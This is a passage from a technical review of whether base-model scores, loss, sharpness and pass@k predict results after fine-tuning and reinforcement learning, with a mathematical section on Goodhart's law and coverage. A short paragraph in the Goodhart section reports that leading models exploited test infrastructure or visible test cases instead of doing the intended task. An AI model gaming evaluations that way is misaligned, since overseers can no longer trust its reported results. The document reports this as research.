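The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, Tr(H), sums the loss's curvature along each weight. Yano and colleagues measured sharpness by this trace. The noise test of Springer and colleagues measures a weighted version of it, and Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise and recording how much the model's predictions changed. The finding that sensitivity grows therefore describes sharpening but does not explain why it happens, which the learning-rate account tries to explain.

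There is strong evidence that the training settings have an effect, because the experimenters changed them directly, but weaker evidence that they work through sharpness. Yano and colleagues found that sharpness, measured by the trace, was two to three times higher in models whose learning rate had decayed. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the trace and performance after SFT was −0.709. This is based on only seven models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.09. Lowering the learning rate also changes the loss and the features, and either could affect fine-tuning.

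Rofin and colleagues varied sharpness directly in a toy network with 100 inputs. They trained two versions at the same learning rate but with different starting sharpness, and the one that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more. For full-sized language models, they cite Watts and colleagues (2026), who reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining. That is closer to the test one would want, though some ways of controlling sharpness, such as keeping the learning rate higher, also change other things.

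The results from the chemical models are evidence against sharpness as a general explanation. The trace fell steadily during pretraining, so the models were becoming flatter, yet their frozen features were getting worse. Across tasks, the correlation between the trace and results after fine-tuning ranged from negative to positive. Sharpness may not affect the performance of frozen features, because the pretrained weights stay fixed and it does not matter how easily a change would damage them. The decline in the frozen features looks more like the one in the vision experiments, where the last layers became too specialised in the pretraining task.

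The trace also adds up the curvature in all directions, while fine-tuning moves the weights in particular ones. A model could be very sharp overall but flat in the directions a given task requires, and would then lose little. This may be one reason a single number for each checkpoint predicts some tasks and not others.

Han and colleagues instead explain the effect by how well a model learns something new, rather than how much it forgets. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features of their models to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Models with higher pretraining weight decay generally had features that separated these categories better, and models with more separable features tended to do better after fine-tuning. This may be because fine-tuning needs to change the model less when its features already make the useful distinctions clear.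 Higher weight decay also simplified the attention layers and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues describe all three mechanisms as correlational, since they could not change one while holding the others fixed.

Rofin and colleagues describe sharper models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones, whereas Yano and colleagues treat flatness as the property that makes a model adaptable. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Rofin and colleagues tracked the loss of general abilities, while Yano and colleagues averaged a test of instruction following with tests that rely partly on knowledge from pretraining. In the first experiment, models trained without learning-rate decay did no better at either size on MMLU, the test that depends most on such knowledge. These models may still have forgotten less during SFT but started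 from a lower score. Testing MMLU before and after SFT would show whether they did, but Yano and colleagues report it only afterwards.

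## Comparisons across released language models: do base-model scores predict results after post-training?

The experiments on learning rates and weight decay compared models that differed in one setting. Choosing among released base models is harder because they differ in size, data, architecture and length of training all at once. Post-training every candidate costs too much, so developers usually choose by the base models' benchmark scores.

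### Recognising a good answer

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their developers' released instruction-tuned versions. The base models' accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the tuned versions' results on HealthBench, where a model gives medical advice and a grader checks it against a list of criteria. Writing good advice requires completeness, caution and attention to what the user asked, as well as the knowledge needed to pick the right option.

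Since base models don't reliably follow instructions, Li and colleagues tested whether they can recognise a good answer instead of writing one. They had one language model write an answer that met every criterion for a prompt, and a second one check it. The first model then wrote a flawed version of about the same length, which broke between one and five chosen criteria and met all the others. In a question about cardiac arrest, for example, the flawed answer might recommend vasopressin as a substitute for epinephrine. For a base model θ and a task T, the score is

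S(θ, T) = average of 1[log P(y⁺ | x) > log P(y⁻ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the good answer and y⁻ the flawed one. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the good answer the higher probability. Li and colleagues built 28,683 pairs from four benchmarks and correlated the base models' scores with the tuned versions' results on the original benchmarks.

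| Benchmark | Task | Pearson r | Spearman ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Follow complex instructions | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| PRBench | Answer legal and financial questions | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench | Give medical advice | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| WritingBench | Creative writing | 0.62 | 0.63 |

### How much the 0.91 shows

Li and colleagues describe their result as a correlation above 0.9, but it reached that level only on AdvancedIF, where plain perplexity did just as well, at 0.93. The new test was more useful on HealthBench, where its correlation was 0.67 and perplexity's was only 0.04. With 16 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.67 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The new test's main advantage is that it works at least moderately well on all four benchmarks.

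The tuned versions also had different post-training. Even within the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter base model was paired with a later tuned release than the 8-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues take the high correlations as a sign that the test works whatever post-training follows. They may be right, since differences in post-training would normally add noise and lower a correlation. But a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, which would raise the correlation without the base model being the cause.

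Eight of the 16 models belong to the Qwen families and three to Gemma 3, so the sample contains fewer than 16 independent cases. In the published results, a model's score on the AdvancedIF pairs correlates at about 0.75 with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger models usually do better after post-training as well, so the test needs to predict post-training results better than parameter count does. Li and colleagues do not report this comparison.

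The test they ran also differs from the formula. They gave the base model two worked examples, then showed it both answers, labelled A and B, and asked it to pick one. Guessing would give 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% on the easiest AdvancedIF pairs, and swapping the order of the answers made almost no difference to its results. Perhaps it often failed to give a usable choice, since the prompts ran to thousands of tokens. In that case the score partly measures how well a base model handles long, exam-like prompts. That ability might well help predict results after instruction tuning, but it is different from the ability to recognise which answer is better.

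Li and colleagues held post-training constant by training three Qwen models on HealthBench with the same reinforcement learning (RL). The models' final ranking matched the ranking of their base scores, with Qwen3-4B ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-7B. This is the most relevant comparison for a developer, but three models would match the predicted order by chance one time in six.

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025), Zeng, Hui and colleagues pretrained 50 models with different data and objectives, all with one billion parameters to remove the effect of size. They tried to predict which model in each pair would do better after supervised fine-tuning. Perplexity works well when models differ greatly in size, but it was misleading here. New measures taken from pretraining cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half.

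### From SFT scores to results after reinforcement learning

Within post-training, companies often give SFT and RL to separate teams, and the SFT team tends to pass on the model with the best benchmark results. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model is also the best after RL. They used more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models on mathematics, starting from Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3-4B. The Llama and Mistral models were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern the later steps of post-training more than the choice of a base model.

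For RL, Kang and colleagues used GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question (16 in their setup), a program checks them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They measured the outcome as average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Across the Llama models, SFT scores explained 43% of the variation in results after RL. Repeating SFT examples was one cause of the mismatch between SFT scores and RL results. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its result after RL stopped improving after two. In one comparison, a Llama model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower on the MATH-500 benchmark after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but 5.94% higher after RL. However, for the same amount of SFT computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all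 of them, both before and after RL.

Short examples also made SFT scores misleading. They resemble what the model already writes, so training on them raised the SFT score quickly, but after RL these models did worse than models trained on randomly chosen examples. Qwen3-4B was the most extreme case. Every SFT recipe raised its score substantially, yet with several of them it did worse after RL than it did without SFT.

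Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model has overfitted to repeated data. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table gives rank correlations with the results after RL.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
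| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

A rank correlation of 0.75 means that roughly 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means roughly 90% are. The last two rows omit held-out loss because there is no common held-out set for fairly comparing models trained on different kinds of examples.

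The first two rows cover only 16 and 10 models, so no single row is decisive, but pass@64 was a better predictor than SFT accuracy in all four. The table leaves out Qwen3 because its results after RL were too similar to rank, so the better predictors are untested on the model for which SFT scores were least informative. The predictions and outcomes also come from the same seven benchmarks, so correlations with performance on other tasks are probably weaker.

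### Why pass@k can predict the outcome of reinforcement learning

To estimate pass@k, the tester generates n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c correct ones. The chance that a random selection of k answers contains at least one correct answer is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The tester then averages this over all the problems. Suppose 4 of 256 answers are correct. Accuracy on a single attempt, pass@1, is then only 1.6%, but pass@64 is 69%.

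Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank models differently. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. Model A has the higher pass@1 (50% against 30%), but model B has the higher pass@64 (almost 100% against 50%). Model B has far more to gain from RL because it already solves every problem some of the time.

GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, so if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which RL-trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts, but the base models often caught up when both had many. This suggests that RL mostly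 makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. The paper also cites theoretical work on coverage, the probability a base model gives to good answers, that supports the link between a base model's success rate and its gains from RL.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) estimates in advance how many groups of attempts will contain a success that uses a new behaviour. In a small artificial environment, RL produced the behaviour when this number was high enough and strengthened old behaviours when it was too low. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single training run could mislead in either direction. The formula fitted to these runs failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, and the researchers could not yet test it with RL on a full language model.

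Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real pretraining that base-model scores can predict results after RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH generally had a higher pass@k after RL too. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%.

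This supports using pass@k to decide whether a checkpoint is ready for RL, but it doesn't show that pass@k is better than pretraining loss. Most of the checkpoints come from the same few runs, in which nearly every measure improves over time, so the loss would probably have tracked the results as well. Bansal and colleagues also left out some runs from early checkpoints in which RL failed to improve the model. Those failures occurred with particular random seeds, as would be expected near a threshold.

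RL can also raise pass@k above the base model's score. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to the checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, but when they applied it after SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell. SFT may have made the answers less varied, which fits the advice in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) to check the diversity of a model's outputs before starting RL.

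### Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement

Bansal and colleagues also pretrained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher on MATH than the smaller model both before and after RL, but RL did not raise its score by more than it raised the smaller model's. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the smaller model's pretraining did increase its gain from RL. The base score was therefore a better guide to the final score than to the gain from RL.

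*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examines this difference problem by problem, using 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models and up to 1,532 competition problems. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once, but in no more than about 10% of attempts. Versions of the same base model largely improved on the same problems, even though most of the versions came from different groups using different data and algorithms.

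Duan used this agreement to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both base models, so random outcomes could not explain a weak prediction. The share of the predictable variation that a signal captures is its squared correlation divided by the squared ceiling. The best signal for the first base model had a correlation of 0.52 on problems with a ceiling of 0.95, so it captured 0.52²/0.95², or 30%. The best signal for the second captured 24%. The same kinds of signal captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy.

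The base model's own pass rate was among the weaker predictors of improvement, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. The correlations are low partly because Duan kept only problems with pass rates between zero and 10%. The result is therefore little evidence about whether pass rates can separate easy problems from hopeless ones, but it suggests that they are poor at ranking the hard problems on which RL might make a difference.

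The results of an earlier post-training run on the same base model were more informative. For the first base model, improvements in one existing version had an average correlation of 0.52 with those in a new version, compared with 0.33 for all the other signals combined. For the second, the figures were 0.34 and 0.17. Part of this advantage is an artefact, because both improvements subtract the same noisy estimate of the base model's pass rate. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than those of the best single signals. Improvements in the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25, so a developer who switches base models loses most of this information.

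### Predicting task accuracy from loss

Developers also use loss to predict how a much larger model will do on benchmarks before they train it. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections. They first predicted a large model's loss from its size and amount of data, then converted the loss L into an average error rate on benchmarks:

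Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from smaller models. For instance, with ε = 0.9, k = 2 and γ = 0.6, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 reduces the error from 57% to 45%, and lowering it further to 2.0 reduces the error to 30%. In this range, each equal reduction in loss raises accuracy by more than the one before.

For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama collection, the predicted average error over 17 tasks was within 0.05% of the true value, in relative terms. The prediction was fitted to smaller models that took a twentieth of the computation to train. Such predictions are useful, but that precision is partly luck. The same method was off by 2.94% on another collection, and leaving the largest of the smaller models out of the fit raised the relative error of the RedPajama prediction to 10.64%.

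In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same models. Gadre and colleagues had tested the models on 46 tasks, and accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the loss fell. On the others, accuracy declined, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

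The two papers' results differ mostly because they measure different things. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. This excludes many tasks on which small models show no progress, although they report that adding such tasks did not invalidate their results. They also predicted the average score, which is much less irregular than scores on single tasks. If the noise on the 17 tasks were independent and of equal size, the average would have about a quarter as much noise as a single task. Their predictions for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the relative error was 26% for the RedPajama model and 80% for the model trained on C4, a collection of web pages. A developer can therefore use the method to check whether a larger model will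 be better overall, but it is not reliable for predicting a particular ability.

The comparison also depends on which held-out text is used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on program code instead, the order reversed. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Models trained on it predict code better, so they are weaker at other things than C4 models with the same code loss.

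The same task can behave differently in different projects. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another set of models. The developers of that second set had used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ showed no trend in the second set only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

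Within a single project and on a single held-out text, the relationship between pretraining loss and task accuracy can be very regular. The single curve in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* holds for every task tested, not just on average. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) instead predict the logarithm of accuracy directly from the training budget. For models with up to 17 billion parameters, this worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because errors in the two steps can compound. Patel and colleagues replace general loss with smooth, task-specific measures, which can remain informative when the loss no longer is.

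All of these predictions are for base models. Gadre and colleagues list the effect of post-training as an open question, so a developer who correctly predicts a base model's accuracy still has to predict how post-training will affect that accuracy.

### Noise between checkpoints

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured how much benchmark scores change from one checkpoint to the next. They tracked seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but fluctuated until the end of training, and the models' answers to many individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

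The 13-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions averaged 50.7 over the last fifth of its checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If two models have independent noise of that size, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 · √2, or 4.1 points, so a gap of less than about eight points between single checkpoints could be noise. The overall score across all kinds of task had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which lowers that threshold to about two points. These thresholds are slightly too strict, because the variation includes any real improvement over the period. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the noise and usually raised the scores a little.

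### When a base-model score is usable

A base-model score is most useful for comparing models from the same family that will go through the same post-training, on a benchmark that resembles the final task. Attempts at mathematics problems predicted later results on such problems, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions were a poor predictor of the quality of medical advice. Under these conditions, a score gap well above the noise is decent evidence that the higher-scoring model will end up better.

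Even then, the score can fail if the candidates differ in a setting that changes how they respond to further training, as the experiments on weight decay and learning rates showed. Kang and colleagues suggest a check that requires much less training than putting every candidate through RL. The developer puts a few of them through RL, fits a line relating their earlier scores to their final results, and uses it to predict results for the rest. If those few do not fall near a line, the score is unreliable for choosing among these candidates.

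## Mathematical results on proxies and on pretraining loss

Experiments on image and language models have shown that a better pretraining score can come with worse transfer. Mathematical results help explain when this can happen. Some apply to any proxy used to choose between options, and others only to pretraining loss.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. Neither statement implies that using the measure makes the outcome worse. A proxy can lose most of its correlation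 with the outcome among the candidates it selects and still give better results than choosing at random.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a target.

The *regressional* mechanism requires only noise, and no inexact proxy can avoid it. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, the candidate with the highest proxy score is probably both good and lucky. For example, the early checkpoint of a model trained on brain recordings probably owed part of its lead over a later one to luck.

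In the *extremal* mechanism, selecting on the proxy yields candidates outside the range where people observed its relationship to the goal. People may have fitted too simple a curve to that narrow range, which may be why Kornblith and colleagues found a straight line between ImageNet and transfer accuracy while Abnar and colleagues found a curve. The relationship itself may also change beyond some point, as may have happened with OLMo-1B, whose scores before and after instruction tuning diverged at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

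The *causal* mechanism occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not also raise the target, as when a teacher alters test scores. In a less obvious example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but favouring longer answers does not make them more informative. The vision experiments on class separation fit this mechanism well, because several training objectives raised ImageNet accuracy in a way that made the frozen features less useful.

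The *adversarial* mechanism requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward. The results on pretraining scores described so far don't fit this mechanism, because nobody in those experiments was trying to mislead the person using the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also ruled it out for its own experiments, arguing that the models were not capable enough. Models may now be capable enough. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a report by the evaluation organisation METR on leading models that exploited the test infrastructure or visible test cases instead of doing the intended task.

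Ulurmak and Kurban warn against identifying a mechanism from its symptoms alone. For example, either range restriction or a real levelling-off could have caused the weak correlation among the best ImageNet networks.

### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Suppose a developer chooses between models whose proxy and target scores follow normal distributions, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. If the correlation is ρ, a model with a proxy score of m has an expected target score of

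E[G | M = m] = ρm

Here M is the proxy and G is the target. The best of 100 models on the proxy scores, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the proxy mean. Its expected target score is 2.26 standard deviations above the target mean if the correlation between M and G is 0.9, and 1.25 if it is 0.5. The table shows how these values change as the developer tests more models.

| Models tested | Best proxy score | Its expected target score, ρ = 0.9 | Its expected target score, ρ = 0.5 |
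|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 |

On average, the model with the highest proxy score is worse on the target than that score suggests. Testing more models still improves the expected result, but slowly. Choosing among 10,000 models with the weaker proxy gives a worse expected result than choosing among 100 with the stronger one, so a developer may gain more from a better proxy than from a larger search. Individual results also vary around these averages. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 models on the proxy has about an 8% chance of being below average on the target.

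Strathern's statement still holds here in one sense. Among the top 1% of models on the proxy, range restriction lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.54, so the proxy ranks them much less accurately. Yet these models average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this a weak Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that with normal distributions, the correlation among the selected candidates approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. By their formula, lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.1 would require keeping only about one candidate in 10⁹⁴.

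*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional mechanism as the easiest of the four to correct, using Bayes' rule. The developer moves each proxy score towards the mean, and moves the noisier scores further. This gives a more realistic forecast, but it can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the target has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, and the noise in a single test run also has a variance of 1. A model that scores 2.5 in one run has an expected target score of 2.5/2, or 1.25. A model that averages 2.0 over three runs has an expected target score of 2.0/(1 + 1/3), or 1.5, so it is the better choice despite its lower proxy score.

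### Errors with heavy tails

The outlook changes if very large errors are not so rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the error, and for most of their theorems they assume that it is independent of the target G. One of their cases has a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, so the chance of an error of at least x falls in proportion to x^(−(β−1)). With β = 3.5, the value in their illustrations, doubling the size of the error makes it 5.7 times less likely, however large it already is. With normally distributed errors, each further doubling reduces the probability by a much larger factor than the last.

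In the table below, the smallest possible error is 0.05. The overall correlation between the proxy and the target is 0.97, which most developers would consider excellent.

| Minimum proxy score | Share of candidates kept | Average target score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 1.02 | 6.3% | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.09% | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.02% | 0.64 |

Selection helps at first, but beyond a certain point it replaces good candidates with ones that have huge errors. To reach a proxy score of 2, a candidate with the best possible target score needs an error of at least 1, and one with the worst needs an error of at least 2. An error of at least 2 is only 5.7 times less likely than an error of at least 1, so many poor candidates also reach that score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases where the correlation between proxy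 and target becomes negative among the top candidates, as it does here. They also studied exponential errors, which are between the normal and power-law cases. With these, the average target score rises and then stays level.

The strong form depends on the tails of both the target and the error. If both follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, so the proxy gets better with stricter selection. If the error has the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under extreme selection. In one illustration by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it began when they kept about one candidate in four million. A developer choosing among a hundred checkpoints would never select nearly that strictly.

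If the error is independent of the target, a candidate with a higher target score is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a lower score. So although strict selection can do worse than mild selection, the selected group can't be worse on average than the whole population. The averages in the table fall towards 0.5 but never below it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this protection disappears without independence. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every target score, but its tail gets heavier as the target score gets worse. Stricter selection increasingly favours candidates with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average target score of those selected falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) also drops the independence assumption.

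El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designer underestimates how quickly users become addicted to its recommendations. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the designer's measure had a true satisfaction of only 986. They describe this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence that such failures occur in practice.

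One of their recommendations seems too strict. From the power-law results, they infer that with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about the top 49% of candidates may be counterproductive. With normal distributions and the same correlation, choosing the best of 100 is a good policy. Even in the heavy-tailed example above, the average target score keeps rising until only about 6% of candidates remain, whereas their rule would stop at about 26%.

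It is unclear how well a power law describes benchmark errors. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a proxy based on accuracy cannot have an unlimited upper tail. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the gap between proxy and target can have a heavy tail even when the proxy does not, because a few candidates with ordinary proxy scores may do extremely badly on the target. To test the fit of a power law, a developer would need target scores for the candidates with the highest proxy scores, not just a correlation across all candidates.

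### Models with the same loss but different features

Even when measured without noise, pretraining loss can fail to predict transfer, because it depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, whereas transfer also depends on the features inside the model. Suppose two models compute the same feature a, and their output layers use only a, in the same way. Only the first model also computes a feature b, which its output layer ignores. The two models output the same probabilities and so have the same loss, but only the first has a useful feature for a later task that depends on b.

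In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether such differences arise in trained language models. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process in which unseen states produce the visible words), and the language model OPT. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in hidden tokens until the loss was close to that minimum, then made three comparisons.

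Across checkpoints of the same model, downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the larger ones did better with frozen features, by 6.9% on the grammar text, 4.5% on the hidden Markov text and 2.0% on the OPT text.

For the third comparison, Liu and colleagues changed the training algorithm by giving one model an extra objective designed to damage transfer without raising the loss. They also tested an imaginary model that works like a lookup table, whose only features are the exact probabilities of the hidden token. The downstream tasks were to identify the grammatical category at particular positions in the sentence's structure.

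| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A accuracy (%) | Task B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to damage transfer | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst transfer, so predicting tokens perfectly does not guarantee the best features for later tasks. The ordinary model must have learned something about the structure of the sentences that is not available in the same usable form in the probabilities alone.

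Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, the opposite of sharpness, which they measure by the trace of the Hessian. Many settings of the weights can give the lowest possible loss, and the training algorithm tends to end up at some rather than others. Even a perfect model cannot predict every token, so individual examples continue to push its weights around. At the minimum, these pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then drifts towards flatter settings, following

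dθ/dt = −¼ ∇_Γ Tr(H(θ))

where θ is the weights, H is the Hessian, and ∇_Γ is the gradient along the set of weights with minimum loss. One unit of t corresponds to 1/η² training steps at learning rate η, so halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as many steps.

The measurements agreed with this account. The model with ordinary training had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7% on a third grammar task, while the model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Among models of different sizes, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Larger models can reach flatter solutions because a large network can reproduce any smaller one by copying its weights, and it can also represent other solutions.

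These are correlations, but Liu and colleagues also prove a direct link in a simple case. A one-layer transformer learns to fill in a missing bracket in sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this by counting the brackets with two neurons or by memorising the answers with many random neurons. The counting solution is the flattest. If the later task is to count the difference between opening and closing brackets in any sequence, a model built on the counting solution and fitted to n labelled examples makes no errors with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

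The theorem about drift covers plain SGD, but the experiments used AdamW. Flatness is also not a general sign of good features, as the experiments with chemical language models showed.

### Coverage and repeated attempts

Another theoretical result concerns language models that get several attempts at a problem. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. If answers are simply right or wrong, the chance of success is pass@N, which the experiments on reinforcement learning found to be a better guide than single-attempt accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why pretraining loss can fail to predict this kind of success. They define the coverage profile of a model π̂ with respect to a distribution of good answers π as

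Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a random prompt and y is an answer drawn from π. The value is the probability that the model assigns y at most 1/N of the probability that π assigns it. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because the model misses fewer good answers.

Suppose each prompt has one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. Model B gives it a probability of 0.2 on every prompt.

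| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Cov₂ | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Cov₁₆ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Success with 1 try | 81% | 20% |
| Success with 16 tries | 90% | 97% |

Model A has the lower loss and is far better with one try, but model B is better from 11 tries onward. Most of model A's loss, 1.38 out of 1.48, comes from the tenth of prompts on which it almost never succeeds. If its probability of success on those prompts were one in a billion instead of one in a million, its loss would rise to 2.17, above model B's, but its success rate with 16 tries would hardly change. The loss keeps rising as the probability of a correct answer falls, even when that probability is already too low for best-of-N to have a realistic chance of finding the answer.

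Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to succeed. If Cov_M is at most one half and the model gets at least 2M·log(1/ε) tries, its expected reward falls short of that of the good answers by at most Cov_M + ε. For M = 10 and ε = 0.01, 93 tries are enough.

Good coverage is also necessary for best-of-N to succeed on every possible task. For any model and any N of at least 2, there is a way of scoring answers that makes best-of-N fall short by at least half of Cov_2N. A model with poor coverage may still do well on a particular task, for example if the answers it misses earn no reward there.

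The coverage profile and the loss are closely related. The average of log(π/π̂) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the loss in excess of the lowest possible loss. The coverage profile is the probability that the same quantity is at least log N. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees good coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

This guarantee can be useless for long answers. An excess loss of just 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over N = 1,000 tokens. The bound is then about 1.7, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

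Coverage can still be good when the KL divergence is huge. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a model learns its frequency from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples contains the event. If none does, the best fit to the data gives the event zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses one case in 1,000.

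Chen and colleagues extend this idea to a theorem about any model that maximises the likelihood of its training data. Leaving out constants, it has the form

Cov_N ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse(N)

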